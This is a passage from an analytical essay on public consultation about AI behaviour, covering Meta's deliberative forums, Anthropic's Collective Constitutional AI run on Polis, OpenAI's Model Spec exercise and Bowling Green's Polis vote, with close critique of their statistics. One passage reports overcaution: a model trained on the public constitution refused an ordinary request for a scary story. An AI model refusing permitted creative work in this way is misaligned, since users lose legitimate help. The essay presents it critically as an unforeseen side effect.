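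The two groups matched closely on gender and fairly closely on age, but less well on education. In Brazil, 42 per cent of participants had secondary school as their highest level, against 54 per cent of the control group, a gap too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. YouGov weighted both groups by education, so these shares should be nearly the same unless the weighting used broader categories. For Spain, Chang and colleagues report that participants were 14.4 points more likely than the control group to have some university-level education, and call the difference statistically insignificant. The 14.4-point figure is probably the result of a misprint. Their table gives the participants' share as 5,880 per cent, but the shares in the other categories imply about 49 per cent, only 3 points above the control group.

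Chang and colleagues also checked whether the groups held similar opinions before the weekend, using 36 of the proposals and a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). With 36 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone should produce about two significant differences per country. The United States had one, Spain two and Brazil three, which is close to what chance would produce.

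Germany had 13. Its participants were generally more cautious than the control group, and on the proposal about romantic relationships they averaged 3.77, compared with the control group's 4.83. Chang and colleagues call the German differences small and point out that the two groups were on the same side of each issue. But the gap on romantic relationships is larger than any change in the German participants' average answers over the weekend.

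Dropout is another weakness. Three quarters of the control group answered the second survey, but only 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate turned up, and the organisers did not send the second survey to those who stayed away. The people who came may already have been more open to changing their minds. Comparison with the control group can therefore rule out the news as an explanation, but it can't fully separate the effect of deliberating from differences in who chose to take part.

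### How far opinions moved

The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. It also rose by 4.1 points in Brazil, 4.6 in Germany and 8.8 in Spain. Chang and colleagues give no control-group figure for this question, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the forum. Some of it may have come from trying chatbots, as the share of Americans in the sample who had used ChatGPT or something similar went from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys.

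For the proposals, Chang and colleagues make a proper comparison by subtracting the change in the control group's average rating from the change in the participants' average rating.

| Proposal | Country | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | United States | 5.11 to 4.15 | 5.14 to 4.77 | −0.60 |
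| The same proposal | Brazil | 5.08 to 4.02 | 5.75 to 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 to 8.15 | 7.33 to 7.17 | +0.99 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | 5.38 to 6.27 | 5.35 to 5.55 | +0.70 |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | Germany | 5.32 to 5.80 | 6.02 to 5.49 | +1.01 |

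The American result on past conversations is fairly convincing. Participants and the control group started in almost the same place, and opposition among participants rose from 36 to 52 per cent. But opposition also rose more than a third as much in the control group, which had discussed nothing. The Spanish result on humanlike chatbots is stronger, since the groups again started level and support among participants rose from 46 to 62 per cent.

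The German result is much weaker than it looks. More than half of the difference arose because the control group, which had started out much more favourable than the participants, became less so. When two groups start apart and then converge, random variation in the first survey may explain part of the change.

Subtracting the control group's changes makes the forum's overall effect look smaller. Among American participants, average ratings of 16 of the 36 proposals changed significantly between surveys, but only four of those changes differed significantly from the control group's. This is partly because a difference between two changes is harder to measure than a single change. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about seven. So the forum very probably did change opinions, typically by half a point to a point on the eleven-point scale.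 Opinion changed far more in the Japanese pension poll, where support fell by 40 percentage points.

Some of the rise in support came from people who had no opinion before. In Germany, agreement that informational chatbots should be predictable rose from 63 to 75 per cent, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 14 to 3 per cent and disagreement hardly changed. This is arguably as good a result for deliberation as a change of mind, because these people had formed a considered judgment.

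Meta's public account exaggerates the shifts in participants' views. Broxmeyer wrote for the company in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. The only change of that size in Chang and colleagues' national results was on a knowledge question. The share of German participants who could say what it means when a chatbot hallucinates rose by 20.5 percentage points. The largest shift on any proposal was about 16 points.

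### What participants learned

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. They improved most on hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. The share of correct answers rose from 34 to 50 per cent in the United States and from 40 to 60 per cent in Germany, but only from 25 to 33 per cent in Brazil.

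Participants learned less about how the technology works. After the weekend, 37 per cent of the American participants could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 30 per cent, while the Brazilian figure fell slightly. Only 24 per cent of the Americans knew what kind of data developers use to train language models. These figures are low for people who had just spent a weekend on the subject with access to experts. A person doesn't need to understand training data to decide whether a chatbot should remember users' conversations without telling them, but that knowledge matters more for proposals about which sources a chatbot should rely on.

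Participants in every country rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. That is encouraging, but people can enjoy a discussion in which nobody answers anyone else's arguments. Surveys also can't show whether a participant changed her mind because of another member of her group, an expert, the briefing materials or her own use of ChatGPT. Transcripts would be better evidence of how participants reasoned, but in 2024 Chang and colleagues left analysis of them for later publications.

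### Larger and smaller forums

Meta had already held a much larger forum in December 2022, on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the virtual-reality spaces where people meet as avatars. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, while Meta gives the sample as 6,488. The forums since then have been smaller.

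| Forum | Date | Countries | Participants | Average per country | Margin of error for a random sample of that average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse | December 2022 | 32 | over 6,300 | about 197 | 7.0 points |
| Chatbots | October 2023 | 4 | 1,545 | 386 | 5.0 points |
| AI agents | October 2024 | 5 | 887 | 177 | 7.4 points |
| AI agents, several companies | November 2025 | 2 | 503 | 252 | 6.2 points |
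| AI wearables | November 2025 | 2 | 550 | 275 | 5.9 points |

The metaverse forum had four times as many participants as the chatbot forum but only about half as many per country, so it was a less precise guide to what Brazilians or Germans would think. But it was broader, because people in 32 countries had some chance of being selected.

The October 2024 forum extended that chance to people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants discussed nineteen proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, reports that they wanted to choose actively what an agent remembers about them and wanted agents to be open about the tasks they had completed. The summary describes the participants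 as representative samples of each country's general population, but gender is the only characteristic it singles out as representative. The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, which excluded people in India who spoke only Tamil and people in Nigeria who spoke only Hausa.

In November 2025 the Stanford lab ran a forum on AI agents for several companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The forum was again a Deliberative Poll, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Academics and outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials, and some of them also served as experts. This is an improvement on a forum for a single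 company, since the agenda is not set around one firm's products.

Participants in this forum were happy for agents to do low-risk and repetitive tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these tasks if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture by asking about it instead of guessing from location or language. The lab plans another forum with more companies in 2026.

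Meta held a forum on AI wearables, also in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share of its 319 American participants who saw AI as having a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent. Even after deliberating, they were less positive than the 2023 participants had been before they started. These were different people, and the question had dropped the word "generative" in places, but the starting figure fell by nearly 12 points between the two forums, more than opinion shifted during either weekend. The considered judgment of a sample from 2023 may not be a good guide to what a similar sample would conclude two years later.

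Participants learned much the same kinds of things as before. The share of American participants who knew what a hallucination is rose from 38 to 55 per cent, but the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving understanding of how AI works. The lab compares participants with the control group only before the event, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change in participants' opinions came from deliberating.

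### The people outside the sample

Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as a new "method for making decisions", but in practice they are advisory. Meta credits the metaverse forum with a direct role in its decision to add "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to its public virtual worlds. After the chatbot forum, Broxmeyer said only that teams had been reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. Because Meta keeps the final decision, users outside the sample still defer to the company, so Lafont's objection to binding mini-publics does not apply directly.

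About three billion people used at least one of Meta's apps every day in 2023, so the chatbot forum included roughly one in two million of them. The metaverse forum, the largest of the series, would include about one in 500,000. Not all of those people use Meta's chatbots, but the 393 American participants were also fewer than one in 600,000 American adults.

The recruitment figures also give some idea of how many people would take part if Meta invited everybody. About 13 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed would have come, and they were probably more willing than most because they belonged to a survey panel. That is within the 10 to 15 per cent that Landemore thinks might be enough for mass deliberation, but far short of the bulk of the population that Fishkin requires.

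## Collective Constitutional AI: a thousand people voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023, the same year as Meta's chatbot forum, the AI company Anthropic also asked Americans how a chatbot should behave, but its participants never met. About a thousand adults wrote short rules and voted on each other's, and researchers trained a language model on the rules that did best. Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI. They called it Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, or constitution.

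Participants voted on Polis, an online tool designed for large crowds. Anthropic used it with a recruited sample about the size of an opinion poll's, so Anthropic gave up mass participation, as Meta did in its forums. Unlike Meta, it did not hold a weekend of discussion.

### How Polis maps opinion

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool works. The organisers post a question and a few "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. Small and colleagues, who include the tool's makers, left out reply threads because they let individuals drag a conversation off topic.

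Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. With 275 statements, each participant's row is a list of 275 numbers, which gives her a position in a 275-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, so Polis reduces it to a flat map with a standard technique called principal component analysis. The technique finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Polis plots everyone on those two axes, so people who vote alike end up close together.

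Most of the table is usually empty, since few people vote on everything. Polis fills each gap with the average vote of the people who did vote on that statement. This makes someone who has voted very little look like an average participant and pulls her towards the middle of the map. Polis therefore leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and moves everyone else outwards by a factor of

√(*C* / *C*ₚ),

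where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that participant *p* voted on. A person who voted on 38 statements out of 275 would end up 2.7 times as far from the centre. Small and colleagues admit that this correction is somewhat ad hoc.

Polis then divides the map into opinion groups using *k*-means clustering. The software places a set number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

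The best-known example is a 2015 conversation about whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. Close to 2,000 people took part, and Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against. Both groups agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance, which a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed. The map's two axes captured 22 per cent and 6.2 per cent of the variation in votes, so it left out more than 70 per cent. Much of that was probably noise, but an opinion group is still a rough summary of how people voted.

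Polis also selects which statements people see. It favours statements that are new, that many people agree with, that few people skip, or that help place participants on the map. A statement with no votes gets a large boost, which mostly disappears by the time it has 15 votes.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person, though they give the average as 34, which is the number of votes divided by the number of statements instead of people. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

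The researchers then cut about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. They removed duplicates, gibberish and hateful or irrelevant remarks, and rewrote badly phrased statements where they could. They also counted some proposals as irrelevant because a constitution could not put them into effect. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. This was a sensible reason to leave the rule out of training, but a company might still want to know whether the public thinks a chatbot should report its users.

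The researchers also wrote the 21 seed statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, given that there were eventually 275 statements. But nine of the 21 appear in much the same words among the 75 principles of the final public constitution, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's. Examples are the rules against threatening language and against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. People may well have supported these rules on their merits, and someone else might have proposed them anyway.

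The researchers gave every statement a score called group-aware consensus and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, because they wanted to change as little as possible about the training. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so more than half the statements fell below it. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful."

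### The arithmetic of group-aware consensus

Group-aware consensus multiplies together the level of agreement in each opinion group. For a statement *s* and two groups, A and B,

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*).

Each additional group adds a term to the product. Small and colleagues estimate each probability as (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted), counting only members of that group. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. If three members of a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 4/5 instead of 1, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2. The added 1 and 2 matter very little once a group has cast a hundred votes, so the examples below ignore them.

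The exercise produced two groups. Suppose group A has 800 members, group B has 200, and everyone votes on two rules, one that the chatbot should be cheerful and one that it should be brief.

| Rule | Support in group A | Support in group B | Support overall | Group-aware consensus | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cheerful | 100% | 70% | 94% | 0.70 | dropped |
| Be brief | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | kept |

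The brevity rule passes with 860 supporters, but the cheerfulness rule fails with 940 because the 60 people who don't support it all belong to the smaller group.

A person's weight depends on the size of her group. One more supporter raises support by 1/800 in group A and by 1/200 in group B. When the two groups support a rule equally, a vote from group B changes the score four times as much. The smaller group also has something close to a veto. Support in group A cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a rule fails whenever support in group B is below 72.3 per cent. This means that 56 of the 1,000 people, all in group B, can block a rule by withholding their support.

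Passing has the same effect on the score as disagreeing, because Polis divides the number of people who agreed by the total number who voted, including those who passed. If 80 per cent of both groups support a rule and the rest pass because they are unsure, the score is 0.64 and the rule fails, even though nobody opposes it.

### Equality between people and equality between groups

A plain count of supporters would pass Fishkin's test that each voter have an equal chance of being decisive. Group-aware consensus fails it because each member of the smaller group has more power over the result, much as voters in small states do in the United States Senate.

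The best defence of the score rests on a different idea of equality, that each body of opinion deserves an equal say however many people hold it. Small and colleagues say the score helps protect against the tyranny of the majority, a concern similar to Fishkin's early value of non-tyranny. Under a simple count, a permanent minority can lose every vote and still have to live with the same chatbot as everyone else. There is therefore some reason to think the score can find rules that people with different views could accept.

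That argument is weaker for opinion groups than it would be for a religious or linguistic minority. In Anthropic's exercise, software assigned participants to group A or group B based on their votes on statements people had submitted, and a different set of statements might have split the same people differently. The score also doesn't protect dissenters spread evenly across both groups, like the 140 people who did not want the chatbot to be brief. And Fishkin's non-tyranny concerned severe losses, which few rules about a chatbot's manners would cause.

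There is also a technical dispute about whether the score finds common ground at all. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show that it does not account for group size. In their example, 100 voters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 support a proposal. If 60 per cent of each group supports it, the score is 0.36. If 30 people from each group support it, the score is 3/7 × 1, or about 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not support it. For a fixed number of supporters, the score is highest when equal numbers come from each group. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group, which would favour the proportional split. That measure would also have ranked brevity above cheerfulness, by 0.86 to 0.70.

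Blair and colleagues object more generally to dividing people into groups only once. In data from the 2007 French presidential election, 47 per cent of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and his supporters came from across the political range. Group-aware consensus nevertheless ranked him eleventh of the 12 candidates because of where the clustering divided the groups. They propose splitting participants into supporters and opponents of each statement in turn and averaging a score over all those splits, which would make the result depend much less on any single division.

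Blair and colleagues also deleted some of the French votes to see how well each method coped with gaps. When most votes were missing, group-aware consensus produced unreliable rankings. Under a simulation of how Polis picks statements to show, the method's rankings at low voting rates tended to run opposite to those from the full data. The problem may be less severe in Anthropic's exercise. People there voted on about 14 per cent of the statements, but that came to 38 votes each, which gives the software much more data for sorting them into groups. At a similar rate of 15 per cent, people in the French test voted on only about two of the 12 candidates. Blair and colleagues say they followed Polis in discarding voters with fewer than seven votes, and if they did so in this test, hardly anyone was left to group.

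A simpler problem is that each statement received few votes. Even if all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, the average is only 139. Suppose a statement's 139 votes are split equally between two groups and 85 per cent of each group truly support it, which puts its true score at the cut-off. The 95 per cent range for its measured score would then run from about 0.62 to 0.82. The median score was 0.70, so many statements must have been close enough to the cut-off for chance to determine whether they were included.

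Using group-aware consensus instead of a simple count may not have changed the constitution very much, because Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. They measured it as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which means about 87 per cent were on one side if nobody passed. The clearest exclusions were two contradictory seed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of agreement across the groups. A chatbot's maker would still have to decide what the model does when those values conflict, and the public constitution contains no guidance on this.

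### Who was asked

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited participants to match American adults by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because its tools did not track it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative", which seems fair for those four characteristics.

Huang and colleagues used two screening questions to select people who had both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months, so the sample did not represent people who knew little about AI. Pilots without these questions had drawn more spam, and attempts to educate participants had not solved the problem.

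Huang and colleagues assumed the screening would not bias the sample too much, because a March 2023 survey had found that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But that figure implies that about two in five had not heard of it, and reading about a technology and discussing it with family is a much stricter test than having heard of it. By Fishkin's standard, people who failed the test had no chance of selection, even though they may have had different worries and would still have to deal with chatbots at work or when contacting their bank.

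Meta's forum that year required no familiarity with AI and instead gave everyone briefing materials. Teaching people about a subject costs far more than filtering out those who don't know it. Huang and colleagues recommend more education for future exercises in communities with little exposure to AI, which could also have helped include the Americans who were excluded.

People in the sample did not have equal influence over which statements the others voted on. Participants could write as many statements as they liked once they had cast 30 votes. In Taiwan's Uber conversation, only about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants submitted any. Anyone with the time to vote on a hundred statements also affected more of the results than someone who stopped at 30.

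Mass participation was limited, since the 1,002 participants made up about one in 260,000 American adults. Polis could have handled far more people, so the limit came from Anthropic's choice of whom to recruit. An open invitation would probably have reached more people but lost the demographic balance that made the results worth generalising.

### Whether voting on statements is deliberation

Huang and colleagues describe Polis as a platform for online deliberation. They divide public input into two traditions, one that counts preferences and one that has people weigh arguments in discussion, and they say that tools like Polis try to combine the best of both. The votes let organisers count preferences fairly, and inviting participants to add statements lets them raise and consider points the organisers had not thought of.

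Anthropic's participants wrote most of their own agenda, whereas participants in a Deliberative Poll discuss one that other people have drawn up. They asked for responses that suit people with disabilities, something the company's existing constitution did not specifically mention. Reading 38 statements, mostly by strangers, might well give a person new ideas. Small and colleagues add that organisers can show participants the map of opinion groups as it develops, so they can see what people who disagree with them believe. Leaving out replies also prevents the most confident or abusive users from taking over.

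But a statement on Polis is usually a conclusion without an argument. "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" gives nobody a reason to change their mind, and people who vote against it don't have to explain why. Participants had a page of frequently asked questions but no balanced briefing, no experts and nobody to talk to. At ten seconds a statement, 38 votes take a little over six minutes. There was also no survey before and after, so we can't tell whether anyone's opinion changed. Fishkin's definition of deliberation requires a balanced exchange of reasons, so by that definition this was a survey that respondents helped to write, not a deliberation.

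Huang and colleagues come close to conceding this. One of their suggestions for future work is "enabling deliberation between participants", which they contrast with individuals merely contributing statements and voting. The makers of Polis, the Computational Democracy Project, have heard the same complaint. Their *Criticisms of the Methodology* says that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or to develop a consensus. These aims can conflict, because showing people the results while they vote might help them understand one another but could also influence their votes and make the survey less accurate. In Taiwan, face-to-face discussion followed the online stage, so the organisers did not have to rely on Polis for both.

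The lack of discussion shows in some of the rules. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "more convenient" or has "the least jealousy towards humans". Hardly anyone would vote against good qualities, but the rule does not define them. Much of the consensus that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be agreement on wording so general that it commits people to very little. The researchers recognise that people could agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

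The rule to choose the "least scary" response had an effect its supporters may not have foreseen. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined to write one, while the model trained on Anthropic's existing constitution began a story about a woman alone in a house at night. A group discussing the rule for ten minutes would probably have thought of horror fiction and added an exception.

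### The model trained on the result

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, which they call the "Standard" constitution. The training was otherwise the same. In each case, a language model compared possible responses against the written principles, and its choices were used to adjust the model being trained. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid.

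The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and language, against 72.4 per cent for the Standard model. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6 per cent and the Standard model 85.2. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. The Standard model did slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

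The most encouraging result came from a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it. The public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. The improvement on disability fits the public's request for accessibility, but the other improvements are harder to trace to particular rules. Because the test compared only one model of each kind, some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

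Another test compared the models' answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The public model matched the views of every political group slightly less well than the Standard model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. That would fit what participants asked for, since someone can want an impartial chatbot without wanting it to repeat her own views.

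Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model obeyed the public's principles. Some of their examples, such as the scary story, suggest that it did, but they chose those prompts to bring out differences. The results show that a company can train a working model on rules from a thousand members of the public without making it noticeably less capable.

The public constitution was for an experimental model, while the Standard constitution was the one Anthropic was using for Claude, its commercial product. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the exercise a success and expressed hope that developers would build such processes into foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like Claude.

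### OpenAI's exercise on its Model Spec

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later tried to connect public input to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, though they could write in their own language.

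Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about what a model should say. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for judging the responses. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer. Participants did not read the Model Spec or propose rules for it.

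OpenAI's design avoided the main weakness of Anthropic's, because participants ranked four actual responses and so knew what they were choosing between. Their written explanations gave the company reasons as well as votes. But they gave those reasons only to OpenAI and worked through material it had selected, whereas participants in Anthropic's exercise at least read one another's statements.

OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

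The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also says the model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. The model could therefore have agreed with people partly because it had already learned what they like.

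OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In another, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed some things that the reasoning model missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But as the number of participants grows, a researcher can no longer read every response.

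OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some changes for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. The public therefore influenced a document that matters more than Anthropic's experimental constitution, but OpenAI had more discretion over what to accept. In Anthropic's exercise, a published score determined most of the outcome after the researchers had removed some statements.

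OpenAI had some reason to be cautious. Participants judged each response on its own and did not have to consider wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI gives the example of people assessing erotica without considering children's safety. A company would be unwise to adopt rules based on such judgments without further thought, but this is also a reason to let the public do some of that thinking. OpenAI says future methods should give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

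The sample was international but not representative of the world. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population but supplied about a third of the participants. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, too few to say much about opinion in any of them. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of 16 points. The English requirement also excluded most people in many of those countries.

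Before this exercise, OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. The exercise it reported in August 2025 still had about 1,000 participants. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, or roughly 700,000 for every participant.

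## Bowling Green: a town invited to an open online vote with AI summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about a thousand people. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, invited everyone to an online consultation, "What Could BG Be?", which asked what people wanted to see in the county and its main city, Bowling Green, over the next 25 years. The topic was not AI, but the consultation ran on Polis, the voting tool Anthropic had used, and AI software summarised the results. It is the best available test of how many people such a consultation can attract when nobody selects the participants.

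Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) projects that the population will grow from around 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. To prepare, the county's elected head, Judge-Executive Doug Gorman, gathered about 100 local leaders into eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing and public health. A local consultancy, Innovation Engine, then ran the public consultation with the Computational Democracy Project and Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google.

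### How the month ran

Any adult who lived, worked or spent time in the area could take part anonymously between 14 February and 17 March. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that organisers promoted the site in churches, mosques and one-to-one conversations, and handed out publicity in several languages across the county and surrounding rural areas. The local newspaper printed a special edition about an imagined future, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*.

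*BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that by 7 March, about 4,700 people had submitted some 5,500 statements, of which nearly 3,500 remained after moderation. Moderators removed the rest mainly because they repeated other statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, notes that Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator has accepted their statement. The site stopped accepting statements on 10 March and kept the last week for voting.

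The organisers' public report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, gives the final totals as 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. They voted on 3,940 ideas.

### The share of residents who took part

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes the turnout as equivalent to one in ten Bowling Green residents, but participants came from the whole county and some from outside it. The 7,890 participants equal 5.3 per cent of the county's 150,000 people, or one in 19. Only adults could take part, and if they make up three quarters of the population, the share is about 7 per cent.

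That is still more than three times the share of the French population that Landemore estimates took part in the Great National Debate. An earlier Polis exercise in Bowling Green had drawn just over 2,000 people, according to *Augmented Collective Intelligence in Collaborative Ideation* (2023). Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the 2025 consultation the largest town hall in United States history. The consultation has since inspired a national project called "We the People", according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

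But more than nine in ten adults did not take part, even though doing so needed only a phone and a few minutes, the organisers promoted the vote heavily for a month, and the subject was their own town. An open consultation on rules for a chatbot would probably not attract a majority either.

### Who voted, and how often

The county wanted to hear from people of all ages, races and socioeconomic backgrounds, according to County News, the newspaper of the National Association of Counties. The organisers stored no demographic data, so they could not compare participants with the census or weight the results, and nobody can assess political equality in this case. The Computational Democracy Project's manager for the consultation told Horowitz that it was hard to tell who was taking part. She and others were trying to reach rural residents, immigrants and people from a range of economic backgrounds.

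Participatory distortion is likely. Harvard's Ash Center warns that digital tools, like public meetings, can leave out people who lack the time, resources or skills to use them. Having more participants doesn't solve this. The largest conversation in Gelauff's dataset had 33,547 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, so their votes aren't a reliable guide to what Germans in general think.

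The organisers could have learned something about who took part without asking for names. Polis lets them add statements about the voters themselves, such as Gelauff's example, "I currently own a cat". They could have used statements such as "I rent my home" or "I live outside the city" to compare participants, at least roughly, with the county's population.

Participants also differed in how much they voted. They averaged 131 votes each, about the same as the highest average among the 119 conversations in Gelauff's study. The median conversation in that study averaged 32.5. A few enthusiasts could account for most of the difference between 131 and 32.5. Suppose a tenth of the participants, 789 people, each voted on 1,000 ideas. They would have cast 76 per cent of the votes, while everyone else averaged 35. If 90 per cent of these heavy voters and 50 per cent of the others liked an idea,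 and Polis showed ideas at random, its approval rate would be about 80 per cent, even though only 54 per cent of participants liked it.

Polygraph's report doesn't show how the votes were distributed, but the organisers promised to publish the full dataset, which should let researchers check.

The protection against repeated voting is unclear. Jigsaw's guide mentions bad actors but refers organisers to whoever runs their voting platform. Horowitz reports that the site worked best in an internet browser, because visitors would then not be shown statements they had already voted on. This suggests that Polis did not always recognise returning visitors, so some may have voted twice and been counted twice in the total of 7,890.

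Each idea received an average of 263 votes. A hundred people who voted on everything, or one person posing as a hundred, would therefore have supplied 38 per cent of the votes on a typical idea. There is no evidence that anyone did this in Bowling Green. But Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected over concerns about the integrity of their votes, so organisers can't assume it never happens.

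### Voting without discussion or costs

As in Anthropic's exercise, participants voted on short statements and could not reply to them. The average participant cast 131 votes, covering only 3.3 per cent of the ideas. At ten seconds a statement, that takes about 22 minutes, compared with just over six for Anthropic's average participant. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that such limited coverage is unavoidable in very large deliberations, because people see only the ideas they contributed or responded to, so it treats feedback on the overall state of the discussion as essential. In Bowling Green, the AI-generated overview appeared only after voting had closed.

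Jigsaw's guide describes deliberative platforms as often involving small-group discussions and expert input, which are meant to produce informed and reflective opinions. Bowling Green's voters had no such discussions or input, and neither the guide nor the public report mentions briefing materials or experts for participants.

Most of the ideas were presented without a cost, so a person could agree to new sidewalks, a passenger railway and a bigger convention centre without having to choose between them. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which organises the votes for the county's planners, found broad support for bike lanes and trails but more mixed support for projects that required major tax increases or made driving harder. Residents agreed on the need for affordable housing but were more divided over rent regulation, mandates and tax-based solutions.

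The main finding of Apolitical's AI-assisted case study, *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, is that residents agreed far more than they disagreed. More than half the ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Some of this may be real common ground, but agreement is normal on Polis. Across the conversations in Gelauff's study, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes had more people agreeing than disagreeing.

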